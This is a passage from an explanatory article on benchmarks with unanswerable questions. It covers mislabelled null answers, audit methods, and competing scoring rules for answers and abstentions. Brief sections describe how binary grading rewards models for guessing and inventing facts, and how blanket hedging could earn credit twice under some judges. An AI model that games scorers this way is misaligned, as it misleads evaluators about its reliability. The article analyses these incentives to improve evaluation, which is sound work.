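Not all of the 86 dropped questions (34%) had wrong null answers. Some had so many acceptable answers that nobody could list them all. Others were unanswerable but made little sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker made by changing "is" to "isn't". An auditor could reasonably accept the unanswerable label and still remove that question.

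The method also misses a wrong label when every model's answer matches it, because nobody then inspects the question. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

### Finding suspicious items from response patterns

If many systems have answered the same questions, their results can reveal bad labels before anyone rereads the text. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used the responses of 161 systems to the 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. They adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing, which models the probability that a system gets a question right as

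P(correct) = λ ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))).

Here θ is the system's skill and β is the question's difficulty. λ is the highest probability of success any system can reach, and γ, the discriminability, measures how strongly success depends on skill.

On a good question, γ is positive and stronger systems do better. When γ is negative, they do worse. With λ = 1, β = 0 and γ = −1, a weak system with θ = −2 has an 88% chance of being marked correct, and a strong one with θ = 2 has a 12% chance. This can happen when annotators miss an answer and label the question unanswerable. Weak systems also fail to find the answer, so they abstain and get credit, while strong systems find it and lose credit.

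Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, and found that negative discriminability predicted faulty ones. One such question was labeled unanswerable although the passage answered it. However, the three inspectors' chance-corrected agreement on which questions were faulty was only 0.344, so the statistics can flag questions for review, but people may still disagree about them.

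Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed the idea further with 114 models and seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted one curve on which very strong models always match the label and another on which they never do, then compared the fits. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%. But the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests and comparisons of two or more responses, not reading comprehension. The 95% figure also depends on reference labels that GPT-5.4 made by combining several models' judgments, so a correct label could be counted as wrong if strong models share an error.

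### A model that rates sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could judge if a context supports some plausible answer. People labelled 115 question-context pairs from four datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example but no reference answer, matched 93% of the labels. Checking only whether a reference answer appeared in the context matched 81%.

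The published precision and recall are both 93.5%, which means the rater recognised 58 of 62 sufficient contexts and 49 of 53 insufficient ones. With so few items, its true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. The rate at which it wrongly rejects sufficient contexts is even less certain. It rejected 4 of 62, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 16%.

Joren and colleagues then applied the rater to 500 questions from the answerable half of MuSiQue and found that 55.4% had insufficient context. They had cut the contexts to 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

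The rater's known error rates barely change this figure. If *s* is the true share of insufficient contexts, then

0.554 = *s* × 49/53 + (1 − *s*) × 4/62,

which gives *s* = 0.57. But the 115 test items didn't come from MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four steps. If the rater wrongly rejected 30% of sufficient contexts there, *s* would be about 0.41.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the check in which one of MuSiQue's creators agreed with 45 of 50 labels. If half of those 50 contexts were supposed to be sufficient, a 55% error rate would have produced about 14 disagreements in that half, but the check found only five in total. Different rules may explain part of the gap. A context that leaves a name ambiguous fails the sufficient-context criterion, but someone who knows how the question was built may not notice the ambiguity. The 55.4% figure is therefore stronger evidence that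 MuSiQue needs a human audit than it is that half of the answerable questions are mislabelled.

### Using models as filters

Later work shows that a model can be a useful filter while still making many mistakes. For *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about company records, a language model checked whether the evidence supported each reference answer and looked for other faults. Three people then reviewed 50 items that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without seeing its decisions. They rejected none of the accepted items. Of the 50 items the model had rejected, 29 were also rejected by at least one reviewer. The filter would have discarded the other 21, which all three reviewers considered good.

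Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged whether labels were valid. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, and only 2% were caught by all 14.

A yes/no verdict is also a poor way to decide which items people should check first, because it can't rank items that receive the same verdict. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports a test of Joren and colleagues' instructions with GPT-6 Luna on 74,841 records. The model gave both records the same verdict in 26% to 57% of the pairs compared, depending on the dataset. A probability would let an auditor start with the most doubtful items.

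### Labels inferred from lists of relevant documents

Some tests of retrieval-augmented generation, such as the one in *ChatQA*, label a question unanswerable if the search retrieved none of the documents listed as relevant to it.

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that this shortcut gets worse as search improves. They ran four search systems on 858 questions from RECOR, a set of conversations, and kept the top five documents each time. A language model, phi-4, judged whether those documents supported the reference answer. Excluding contexts that gave a partial answer, 68% of the contexts without a listed document were insufficient with the weakest system, compared with 10% with the strongest.

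The benchmark's lists of relevant documents are incomplete, and a better search system finds more of the useful documents that aren't on them. For example, one user asked why glucose meters don't detect other sugars, and the search returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The benchmark counts this document as irrelevant, so a model that gave the right explanation would be marked wrong for not abstaining. Part of the fall from 68% to 10% happens simply because a strong search system leaves fewer insufficient contexts to find (42, against 386 for the weakest).

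phi-4 might have been too generous, so Kochergin and Konovalov also gave it documents fetched for a different conversation. It accepted only 4% of these, although one smaller model accepted 31%. In a separate check, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 250 contexts without knowing which system had fetched them, and its figures fell from 70% to 21%. The size of the effect therefore depends on the judge, but the direction doesn't.

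They also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer the questions. It correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions for which phi-4 had found an answer in unlisted documents. Without any documents, it correctly answered 1%, mainly because it followed the instruction to abstain. This supports phi-4's labels, though another language model graded the answers.

### How to audit a benchmark

An audit should start with a random sample of questions, say 200 with the null answer and 200 with a marked answer. If 14 of the 200 null answers are wrong, the true error rate for null answers is probably between 4% and 11%. The sample should include questions on which the original annotators disagreed. Auditors can also check questions where strong models' answers differ from the benchmark's, but they should keep these separate from the random sample, because they will have a higher error rate than the benchmark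 as a whole.

Two reviewers who didn't make the original labels should judge each question without seeing its label. They need the benchmark's rule for answerability, the same text that models receive, and enough time to read it. A reviewer who says a question is answerable should highlight the evidence. After recording their verdicts, the reviewers can look at answers proposed by several models, since checking a proposed answer is much faster than searching a long page. A third person can settle disagreements and may label a question "debatable".

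The error rate can then be used to correct a score. Suppose a model abstains on a share *a* of the questions labelled unanswerable, a share *e* of those labels are wrong, and the model abstains on a share *b* of the mislabelled questions. Its corrected abstention recall, the share of truly unanswerable questions on which it abstains, is

(*a* − *eb*) ÷ (1 − *e*).

SQuAD 2.0's test set has 4,332 questions labelled unanswerable. If 7% of the labels are wrong, as in the development sample, about 303 of these questions are answerable and 4,029 are not. A model that abstains on 3,900 of the 4,332 has a measured recall of 90%. If it abstains on 10% of the mislabelled questions, about 30 of its abstentions are mistakes, and its corrected recall is 3,870 ÷ 4,029, or 96%.

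The model's corrected recall depends on *b*, ranging from 89% if it abstained on all 303 mislabelled questions to 97% if it abstained on none. Its abstention rate on other answerable questions is a reasonable first guess for *b*, but is probably too low, since answers that annotators missed may also be hard for models to find.

Wrong labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A abstains on 95% of truly unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, while model B abstains on 94% and 30%. Model A is better on both counts. But if 7% of the questions labeled unanswerable actually have answers, A's measured recall is 88.7% and B's is 89.5%.

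## Scoring answers and abstentions

Wrong labels can reverse a ranking, but so can the scoring rule, even when every label is correct. The rule has to assign a value to a right answer, a wrong answer, a correct abstention and a false abstention, and these values differ between benchmarks.

### One total for two kinds of question

Under SQuAD 2.0's rule, only abstaining earns the point on an unanswerable question, while a false abstention earns 0. The total is therefore a weighted average,

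total = (1 − *u*) × *A* + *u* × *N*,

where *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, *A* is the average score on answerable questions and *N* is abstention recall. A program that always abstains has *A* = 0 and *N* = 100, which is why it scores 48.9 on the test set, where 4,332 of 8,862 questions are unanswerable.

A hypothetical system that scores 90 on answerable questions and 40 on unanswerable ones would total 0.511 × 90 + 0.489 × 40, or 65.6, on SQuAD 2.0's test mix. On a second mix, with only a fifth of the questions unanswerable, it would score 80. Another system, with 50 on answerable questions and 82 on unanswerable ones, would also score 65.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 mix, but only 56.4 on the second mix. The SQuAD 2.0 total therefore doesn't distinguish the first system, which answers too readily, from the other, which abstains too readily.

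Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, report accuracy on answerable questions separately from correct abstentions on unanswerable ones. They tested nine language models with and without a search tool, using equal numbers of each type of question. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstentions on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. A single total would have risen by about 3 points, hiding the drop in abstentions. If two-thirds of the questions had been unanswerable, the same results would have lowered the total slightly.

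Some evaluations also report abstention precision, the share of a model's abstentions that are correct, which also depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions. A model that abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones has an abstention precision of 89% if half the questions are unanswerable, but 67% if a fifth are. The false abstention rate is 10% in both cases, which makes it easier to compare across benchmarks.

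### Choosing the cut-off

Some models abstain when the probability they assign to "no answer" exceeds a cut-off. For each model they tested, Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the development set, then applied it unchanged to the test set.

The best cut-off is easy to derive. Let *p* be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and let *q* be the F1 that the model's answer would earn on average if the question is answerable. Abstaining earns *p* on average and answering earns (1 − *p*)*q*, so the model should abstain when

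*p* > *q* ÷ (1 + *q*).

The cut-off is 0.47 for *q* = 0.9 and 0.375 for *q* = 0.6. It is lower for *q* = 0.6 because a model that is worse at finding answers gives up less expected score by abstaining.

However, a model learns its probabilities from the training data, where the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions may be different. In SQuAD 2.0, the odds that a question is unanswerable are about 1 to 2 in the training set and 1 to 1 in the test set. If a model's estimates fit the training data, it will output about 0.31 for a question whose real probability of being unanswerable in the test set is 0.47. Tuning on the development set finds this lower cut-off automatically. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that tuning did slightly better than taking the model's most probable output, and suggested that the different mix might be why.

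The tuned cut-off is no longer the best one if the mix changes again. Suppose only a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. An output of 0.31 now corresponds to a real probability of about 0.18. The model still abstains at that output, which scores 0.18 on average, although answering would score 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The best cut-off for the new mix is 0.64. The model's reading ability has not changed, but it abstains on many questions it would have answered correctly.

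If only the proportion of unanswerable questions has changed, rescaling the odds corrects for it. If the unanswerable questions are also of a different kind, the cut-off has to be tuned again on labelled questions from the new setting. Another option is to adjust the balance during training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did this for one of their Natural Questions baselines by giving null examples less weight, and report that it seemed more stable than moving a cut-off afterwards.

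### Precision and recall over non-null answers

Natural Questions has a measure that gives no direct credit for abstaining. Under the two-of-five rule, some questions require an answer and the rest require the null answer. Then

- precision = correct non-null answers ÷ all non-null answers the system gave,
- recall = correct non-null answers ÷ questions that require an answer,

and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, computed once over the whole set of questions instead of over the words of each answer.

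A system that always abstains gives no correct non-null answers, so its recall is 0. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, and its F1 is 0 by convention. Abstaining can still raise a system's F1 by avoiding wrong answers, which lower precision. Suppose 50 of 100 questions require an answer. A system answers 45 of these, 40 correctly, and also answers 15 of the 50 questions on which it should abstain. Its precision is 40/60, its recall is 40/50 and its F1 is 0.73. If it had abstained on those 15, its precision would have been 40/45 and its F1 0.84.

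Always answering can score above zero under this measure. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that a program that returns the first paragraph of every page gets an F1 of 27.8% on the development set's long answers. That program is the baseline here, as the always-abstain program is for SQuAD 2.0.

A system can also raise its F1 on average by giving answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. If it has given *M* answers, *C* of them correct, and *R* questions require an answer, its F1 is 2*C* ÷ (*M* + *R*). One more answer adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so it raises F1 on average when its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.73 should give any answer that it considers more than about 36% likely to be right.

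### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that common scoring rules encourage language models to make things up. It considers tests that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *c* of being right, guessing scores *c* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, however small *c* is.

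Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, mostly of exam questions, mathematics, reasoning and coding. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and they think its grading instructions may place an honest "I don't know" below a fair response with invented facts. Their argument against such scoring applies equally to a reading benchmark without its unanswerable questions.

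SQuAD 2.0 only partly removes the incentive to guess. Abstaining scores *p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the question is unanswerable, so a system should answer whenever *c*, the probability that its answer is right, is greater than *p*. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that the text has no answer, a 40% chance that its own answer is right, and a 30% chance that the text contains some other answer. Answering scores 0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0.3. The system should therefore answer even though its answer is probably wrong, because a wrong answer to an answerable question scores no lower than an abstention.

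### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and say so in the instructions. Each question would come with a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). Answering then earns

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

on average. This is positive when *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the target.

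| Confidence target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (ordinary right-or-wrong grading) |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)

Examiners have long used such penalties on people, for example in India's JEE engineering entrance exam and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate test for made-up answers has little effect if every other test rewards guessing.

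The proposal needs a change before it suits questions about a supplied text. It gives 0 for every abstention, but on an unanswerable question the null answer is correct. A designer could give 1 for a correct null answer and keep the penalty for wrong answers. Abstaining would then earn *p* on average, and a system should answer when

*c* > *t* + *p*(1 − *t*).

With *t* = 0, this is SQuAD 2.0's rule. With *t* = 0.5 and a 30% chance that the text has no answer, the system needs to be 65% confident before it answers. The instructions would have to explain the credit for null answers, because "answer only if you are more than 50% confident" would no longer describe the best strategy.

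One can object that the target is arbitrary, because a wrong answer about a film does less harm than one about a drug dose, and benchmark designers can't know who will use the model. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching penalties to real harm is impractical, but argue that stating a target at least makes the grading objective, because the same known trade-off applies to every model. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does are each best under some value of it. Reporting results at several targets also makes the choice of any one less important.

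The score also measures calibration and instruction-following, so a model that reads well will still lose points if it is poor at either. I think this counts in the rule's favour for a system that people will rely on, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

Comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at several targets helps separate the two, since a model that follows the targets should answer less often, and more accurately, as *t* rises.

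Large penalties also magnify the effect of wrong labels. Suppose 303 of the null labels in SQuAD 2.0's test set (7%) are wrong. Under the original proposal with *t* = 0.9, a perfect reader would earn 4,530 points on the answerable questions and lose 9 × 303 = 2,727 for finding answers the annotators missed. A penalty of 9 is therefore safe only on a test set with carefully audited labels.

### Credit that depends on the system

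Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, start from a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. They show that this rule ranks systems in the same order as one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for no answer. They object that the half point is arbitrary and that a weak system gets as much credit as a strong one for leaving a question unanswered.

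Their alternative, c@1, credits each unanswered question with the system's accuracy over the whole test. For *n* questions, of which a system gets *r* right and leaves *s* unanswered,

c@1 = (*r* + *s* × *r* ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

A system that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 20 unanswered, scores (60 + 20 × 0.6) ÷ 100 = 0.72. Peñas and Rodrigo rejected several other values for an unanswered question. Those values give the same system the following scores.

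| Credit for each unanswered question | Score | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | Silence costs as much as an error |
| 1 | 0.80 | A system that answers nothing gets full marks |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | Strong and weak systems get the same credit |
| Share right among answered questions (0.75) | 0.75 | One certain answer and silence elsewhere gets full marks |
| Share wrong among answered questions (0.25) | 0.65 | One wrong answer and silence elsewhere gets almost full marks |

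A system that answers everything has a c@1 equal to its accuracy, and one that answers nothing scores 0. In a 2009 shared task of the Cross Language Evaluation Forum, one system got 237 of 500 questions right and 156 wrong and left 107 unanswered, while another got 236 right and 264 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 0.47, but the first has a c@1 of 0.58 and the second 0.47.

c@1 gives weaker systems more incentive to guess, even though a wrong answer is just as bad for the user whichever system gives it. Answering one more question, with probability *c* of being right, raises the score on average only if *c* > *r* ÷ (*n* + *s* − 1). That threshold is about 50% for the system with 60 right and 20 unanswered, but about 17% for a system with 20 right and 20 unanswered.

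Peñas and Rodrigo assume that every question has a correct answer, so abstaining is neither right nor wrong. One could extend c@1 by counting a null answer as right on an unanswerable question and as "unanswered" on an answerable one. If 50 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains would then score (50 + 50 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.75, higher than the system in the example. Counting abstentions on answerable questions as wrong lowers this score to 0.50, the same as under SQuAD 2.0's rule.

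### Scoring stated confidence

A benchmark can also require a confidence figure with each answer and let the user decide when the system should abstain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models with a reward that combines credit for correct answers with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. If the penalty is subtracted from the credit, a right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64.

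A model with a true chance *c* of being right does best by stating *c*, and it then scores *c*² on average. This is never negative, so the rule encourages honest confidence but not abstention. A model can give a poor guess as long as it states low confidence. That is useful if a person or program will filter the answers, but less so if users see every answer and ignore the stated confidence.

### Two systems under three rules

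Suppose a benchmark has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and two invented systems respond as follows.

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 45 | 30 |
| Answerable: wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Answerable: abstained | 0 | 18 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 25 | 45 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 25 | 5 |

Counting each right answer as a full point, their scores are:

| Rule | Bold | Cautious | Winner |
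|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70 | 75 | Cautious |
| F1 over non-null answers | 0.72 | 0.69 | Bold |
| 1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for any abstention | 15 | 23 | Cautious |

Cautious earns points for its 45 correct abstentions under SQuAD 2.0's rule, but not directly under F1. Under the third rule, Bold's 30 wrong answers remove two-thirds of the points it earned. Bold would win if the penalty were below about 0.65, which corresponds to a confidence target of 39%. The ranking also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If only a fifth were unanswerable and each system behaved as before, Bold would win under SQuAD 2.0's rule by 82 to 66.

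Neither system is better in general. Researchers who publish the five counts for each system let readers apply whichever rule fits their own use.

### Recognising an abstention in free text

All these rules depend on being able to tell when a system has abstained. The 2018 models had a separate output for the null answer, but a language model generates sentences, and there are many ways to say that a text doesn't contain the answer.

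Word overlap is a poor test of whether a model has abstained. The training data for *ChatQA* uses one fixed reply for unanswerable questions, "Sorry. I cannot find the answer based on the context". If that were the reference, "The passage does not say" would get a word-level F1 of about 0.13, while "I can find the answer based on the context" would get 0.84.

A program can instead search each reply for listed phrases such as "cannot find" and "I don't know". This takes little computation and works well for a model trained to use one fixed sentence. With other models, it will miss replies such as "The paragraph mentions the treaty but never names it." It will also flag a correct answer as an abstention if the answer contains a listed phrase, for instance when the question is what a witness replied and the witness said "I don't know".

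Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which reads the question and the response and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the response abstains. They labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to refine the judge and tested it on the other half, where it agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. With about 150 test responses, the true agreement rate could be from about 82% to 92%.

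The judge detected 83% of the abstentions that people had identified, so a model that abstained on every unanswerable question might get credit for only 83% of them. Two larger judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, had similar overall accuracy but detected only 75% and 77%. However, when they labeled a response an abstention, they were correct 94% and 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the small judge. Two papers that use different judges can therefore report different abstention rates for identical responses.

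The judge's instructions also affect scores. Kirichenko and colleagues give their judge the benchmark's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on this label in doubtful cases will overstate models' performance. *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) reproduces the same instructions, including the label. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) omits the label but adds "making assumptions" to the signs of abstention. If a user asks what dose to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, the answer "Assuming she weighs 10 kg, give 50 mg" could then count as an abstention.

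### Hedged and partial answers

Judges have the most trouble with responses that express doubt and also give an answer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compares a detector that combines keywords and a model judge against the majority view of human annotators on 100 responses. The detector and the majority agreed on 84. In 13 of the 16 disagreements, the detector reported an abstention where the annotators saw an answer. Some of these responses discussed at length whether there was enough information but ended with a definite answer. Others were valid answers such as "No" or "Neither", which the judge mistook for refusals to answer.

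Xie and colleagues also found that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a person on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the person did not. They consider this bias towards abstention acceptable because it doesn't systematically favour any model, but it would favour a model that hedges more than others. Three model judges agreed with each other on abstentions 92.3% of the time, more often than the main judge agreed with the person, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

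Hedging can also earn credit on both answerable and unanswerable questions. For answerable questions, the grading instructions that Xie and colleagues use give "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as an example of a correct answer about Barack Obama's children. For unanswerable questions, they count expressing uncertainty as abstention. A model that added "but I'm not sure" to every guess could therefore get full marks for its right answers and also be counted as abstaining on the unanswerable questions.

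Scorers can record both whether a response says that the question can't be answered as asked and whether it offers an answer anyway. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for five models that the researchers had pushed towards abstaining on answerable questions by steering their internal activity. Of Qwen 3.5's responses, 28% abstained without attempting an answer, and another 60% abstained but attempted one anyway. Of these 180 mixed responses, 173 rejected the question's premise rather than hedging a guess. Since the questions were answerable, the model's false abstention rate is 28% if only full abstentions count and 88% if mixed responses count too. Recording both facts lets readers calculate either rate.

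## How unanswerable questions change human and model scores

Unanswerable questions can lower a score in two ways. A reader loses points by answering a question the text doesn't answer, and a reader who can abstain may also lose points by abstaining on a question the text does answer. Published results seldom separate these effects, and some comparisons changed other things at the same time.

### People

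The human scores on the two SQuAD test sets moved in opposite directions.

| | EM | F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 82.3 | 91.2 | 8.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 2.6 |

Neither change can be attributed to the unanswerable option, because the method of scoring people changed too. The SQuAD 1.1 figure is based on one person's answer to each question. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and scored the majority answer. They broke ties by choosing an answer over an abstention and a shorter answer over a longer one. They say the SQuAD 1.1 figure probably underestimates human accuracy.

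People's results on answerable questions also changed, as the gap between EM and F1 shows. An abstention scores the same under both measures, so the 2.6-point gap on SQuAD 2.0 comes entirely from the answerable questions, which make up 51.1% of the test set. On those questions alone, the gap is 2.6 ÷ 0.511, or about 5.1 points, compared with 8.9 on SQuAD 1.1. A majority vote discards unusual phrasings, which probably explains most of the difference, although the SQuAD 2.0 test set also has fewer articles (28 instead of 46).

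The totals allow a rough estimate of how often people correctly abstained. If their F1 on answerable questions was still 91.2, they abstained on (89.5 − 0.511 × 91.2) ÷ 0.489, or about 88%, of unanswerable questions. If voting raised that F1, the abstention rate was lower by about one point for each point gained.

Natural Questions is better evidence of how much pooling helps, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored one annotator and a pool of twenty against the same five reference annotations. The pool abstained if fewer than eight of its members had found an answer, and otherwise gave their most common answer.

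| | Long-answer precision | Long-answer recall | Long-answer F1 | Short-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Pool of twenty | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.7 |

Pooling annotators' answers adds 13.8 points to the long-answer F1, mostly by raising recall, even though no one reads more carefully. For every 100 questions that required an answer, the single annotator gave about 84 answers in total and the pool gave 94. A question counts as answerable if two of five other people found an answer, and an individual abstains on many of these questions. The gain on SQuAD 2.0 was probably smaller, since its annotators had just one paragraph to read, but voting could still easily have reduced a larger loss in F1 to the 1.7-point fall.

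A more recent experiment tested people on problems with missing information. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, recruited 126 people online and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person judged six questions, either school mathematics or common sense, as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and then typed an answer or explained what was missing. People recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, but did better on answerable ones, mainly in mathematics. They spent about the same time on both kinds.

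These studies don't show how the option to abstain itself affects human scores, because none of them gave the same people the same questions with and without it. Such an experiment would mainly need to measure how many correct answers to answerable questions become false abstentions when the option is added. The total score would be less useful because it is bound to rise, since nobody can score on an unanswerable question without the option.

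### Models on the two versions of SQuAD

Test-set F1 dropped far more from SQuAD 1.1 to SQuAD 2.0 for the first models that researchers tested on SQuAD 2.0 than it did for people. Each model was trained on the version it was tested on.

| System | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 | 15.2 |
| DocumentQA | 81.0 | 62.3 | 18.7 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 19.5 |
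| People | 91.2 | 89.5 | 1.7 |

The best system scored 5.4 points below people on SQuAD 1.1 and 23.2 points below them on SQuAD 2.0. Its SQuAD 2.0 score was closer to that of a program that always abstains (48.9) than to the human score.

DocumentQA with ELMo lost points on both answerable and unanswerable questions. It abstained on about 66% of the unanswerable questions in the part of the development set that Lee and colleagues labelled by hand. If that rate is typical, its total of 67.6 on the whole development set implies a score of only about 69 on the answerable questions. A system of the same design scored 85.8, about 17 points higher, when every question had an answer. Presumably most of the gap came from false abstentions. The estimate is rough because it combines two papers and compares different articles, but it shows that a model with the option to abstain can lose many points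 even on questions it could have answered.

In 2019, Kwiatkowski and colleagues wrote that systems already outperformed humans on both versions of SQuAD. According to Asai and Choi, several models had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 by January 2021, while the best systems on Natural Questions and TyDi QA still scored below humans. The human score on SQuAD 2.0 comes from crowdworkers whose instructions suggested spending one minute per question, so it isn't an upper limit.

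### Telling a system which questions have answers

Asai and Choi measured how much having to decide whether to answer lowers a system's F1 score. They gave existing systems the correct type of response for each question (a short answer, a long answer only, or no answer), but the systems still had to find the answer.

| System | Long answer, system decides | Long answer, told the type | Short answer, system decides | Short answer, told the type |
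|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETC on Natural Questions | 75.8 | 84.6 | 57.4 | 62.5 |
| RikiNet on Natural Questions | 75.2 | 85.2 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| mBERT on TyDi QA | 65.2 | 78.5 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

On long answers, the decision lowered ETC's score by 8.8 points, RikiNet's by 10.0 and the weaker mBERT baseline's by 13.3. Given the type, ETC produces exactly as many long answers as there are questions that require one, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 84.6. On the other 15.4% of these questions, it chose the wrong paragraph.

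Short answers depend more on finding the right place on the page. Telling ETC the type raised its short-answer F1 by 5.1 points, giving it the correct paragraph raised it by 5.0, and doing both raised it by 10.9, to 68.3.

ETC seems to have made little use of the page when predicting the type, because its type-prediction component was only about as accurate as a question-only baseline. Asai and Choi suggest that ETC's answerability decisions improve mainly at a later step, which tunes the cut-offs for the best F1.

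A system couldn't recover all of the 8.8 points by reading the text better. Five annotators' votes determine the correct type, and on a borderline question those votes depend partly on chance, so a system given the outcome has information that isn't in the text.

For the same reason, the comparison with people is unfair to the annotators. Asai and Choi note that ETC, when given the correct type, comes within 2.6 points of the pool of twenty annotators and easily beats a single one. The annotators, however, were not told which questions had answers.

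An earlier test on Natural Questions gave a similar result by a different method. Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored one of their baselines only on questions with both a long and a short answer, and its long-answer F1 rose from about 55 to 68.0. The system no longer had to decide whether to answer, but the remaining questions may also have been easier, which makes the 13-point gain hard to interpret. Asai and Choi avoided this problem by keeping every question.

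### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well 20 language models abstain, using 20 datasets that together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The datasets include SQuAD 2.0, QASPER and MuSiQue. Most also contain answerable questions, which show whether a model abstains too readily, and few models did.

Abstention recall was nearly perfect on a set of questions about things nobody can know, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after the researchers removed all information about the patient. SQuAD 2.0, QASPER and MuSiQue belong to the "underspecified context" scenario, for which the smallest Llama 3.1 model had an average recall of 69%.

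The table gives each model's average over all the datasets, in percent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 68 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 74 | 53 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 79 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81 | 46 |
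| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80 | 43 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that making models larger has almost no effect on abstention. Results for the three Llama 3.1 models support this. The largest has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall is only 2 points higher. Results for the Tülu models, which are versions of Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained further with an open recipe, don't support it, because the 70B version's recall is 14 points higher than the 8B version's. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model after its initial training on text.

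Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. It raised accuracy in both pairs in the table, but recall fell from 66% to 46% in one and from 71% to 43% in the other. The widely quoted "24%" is the average fall in percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the average fall is about 35%.

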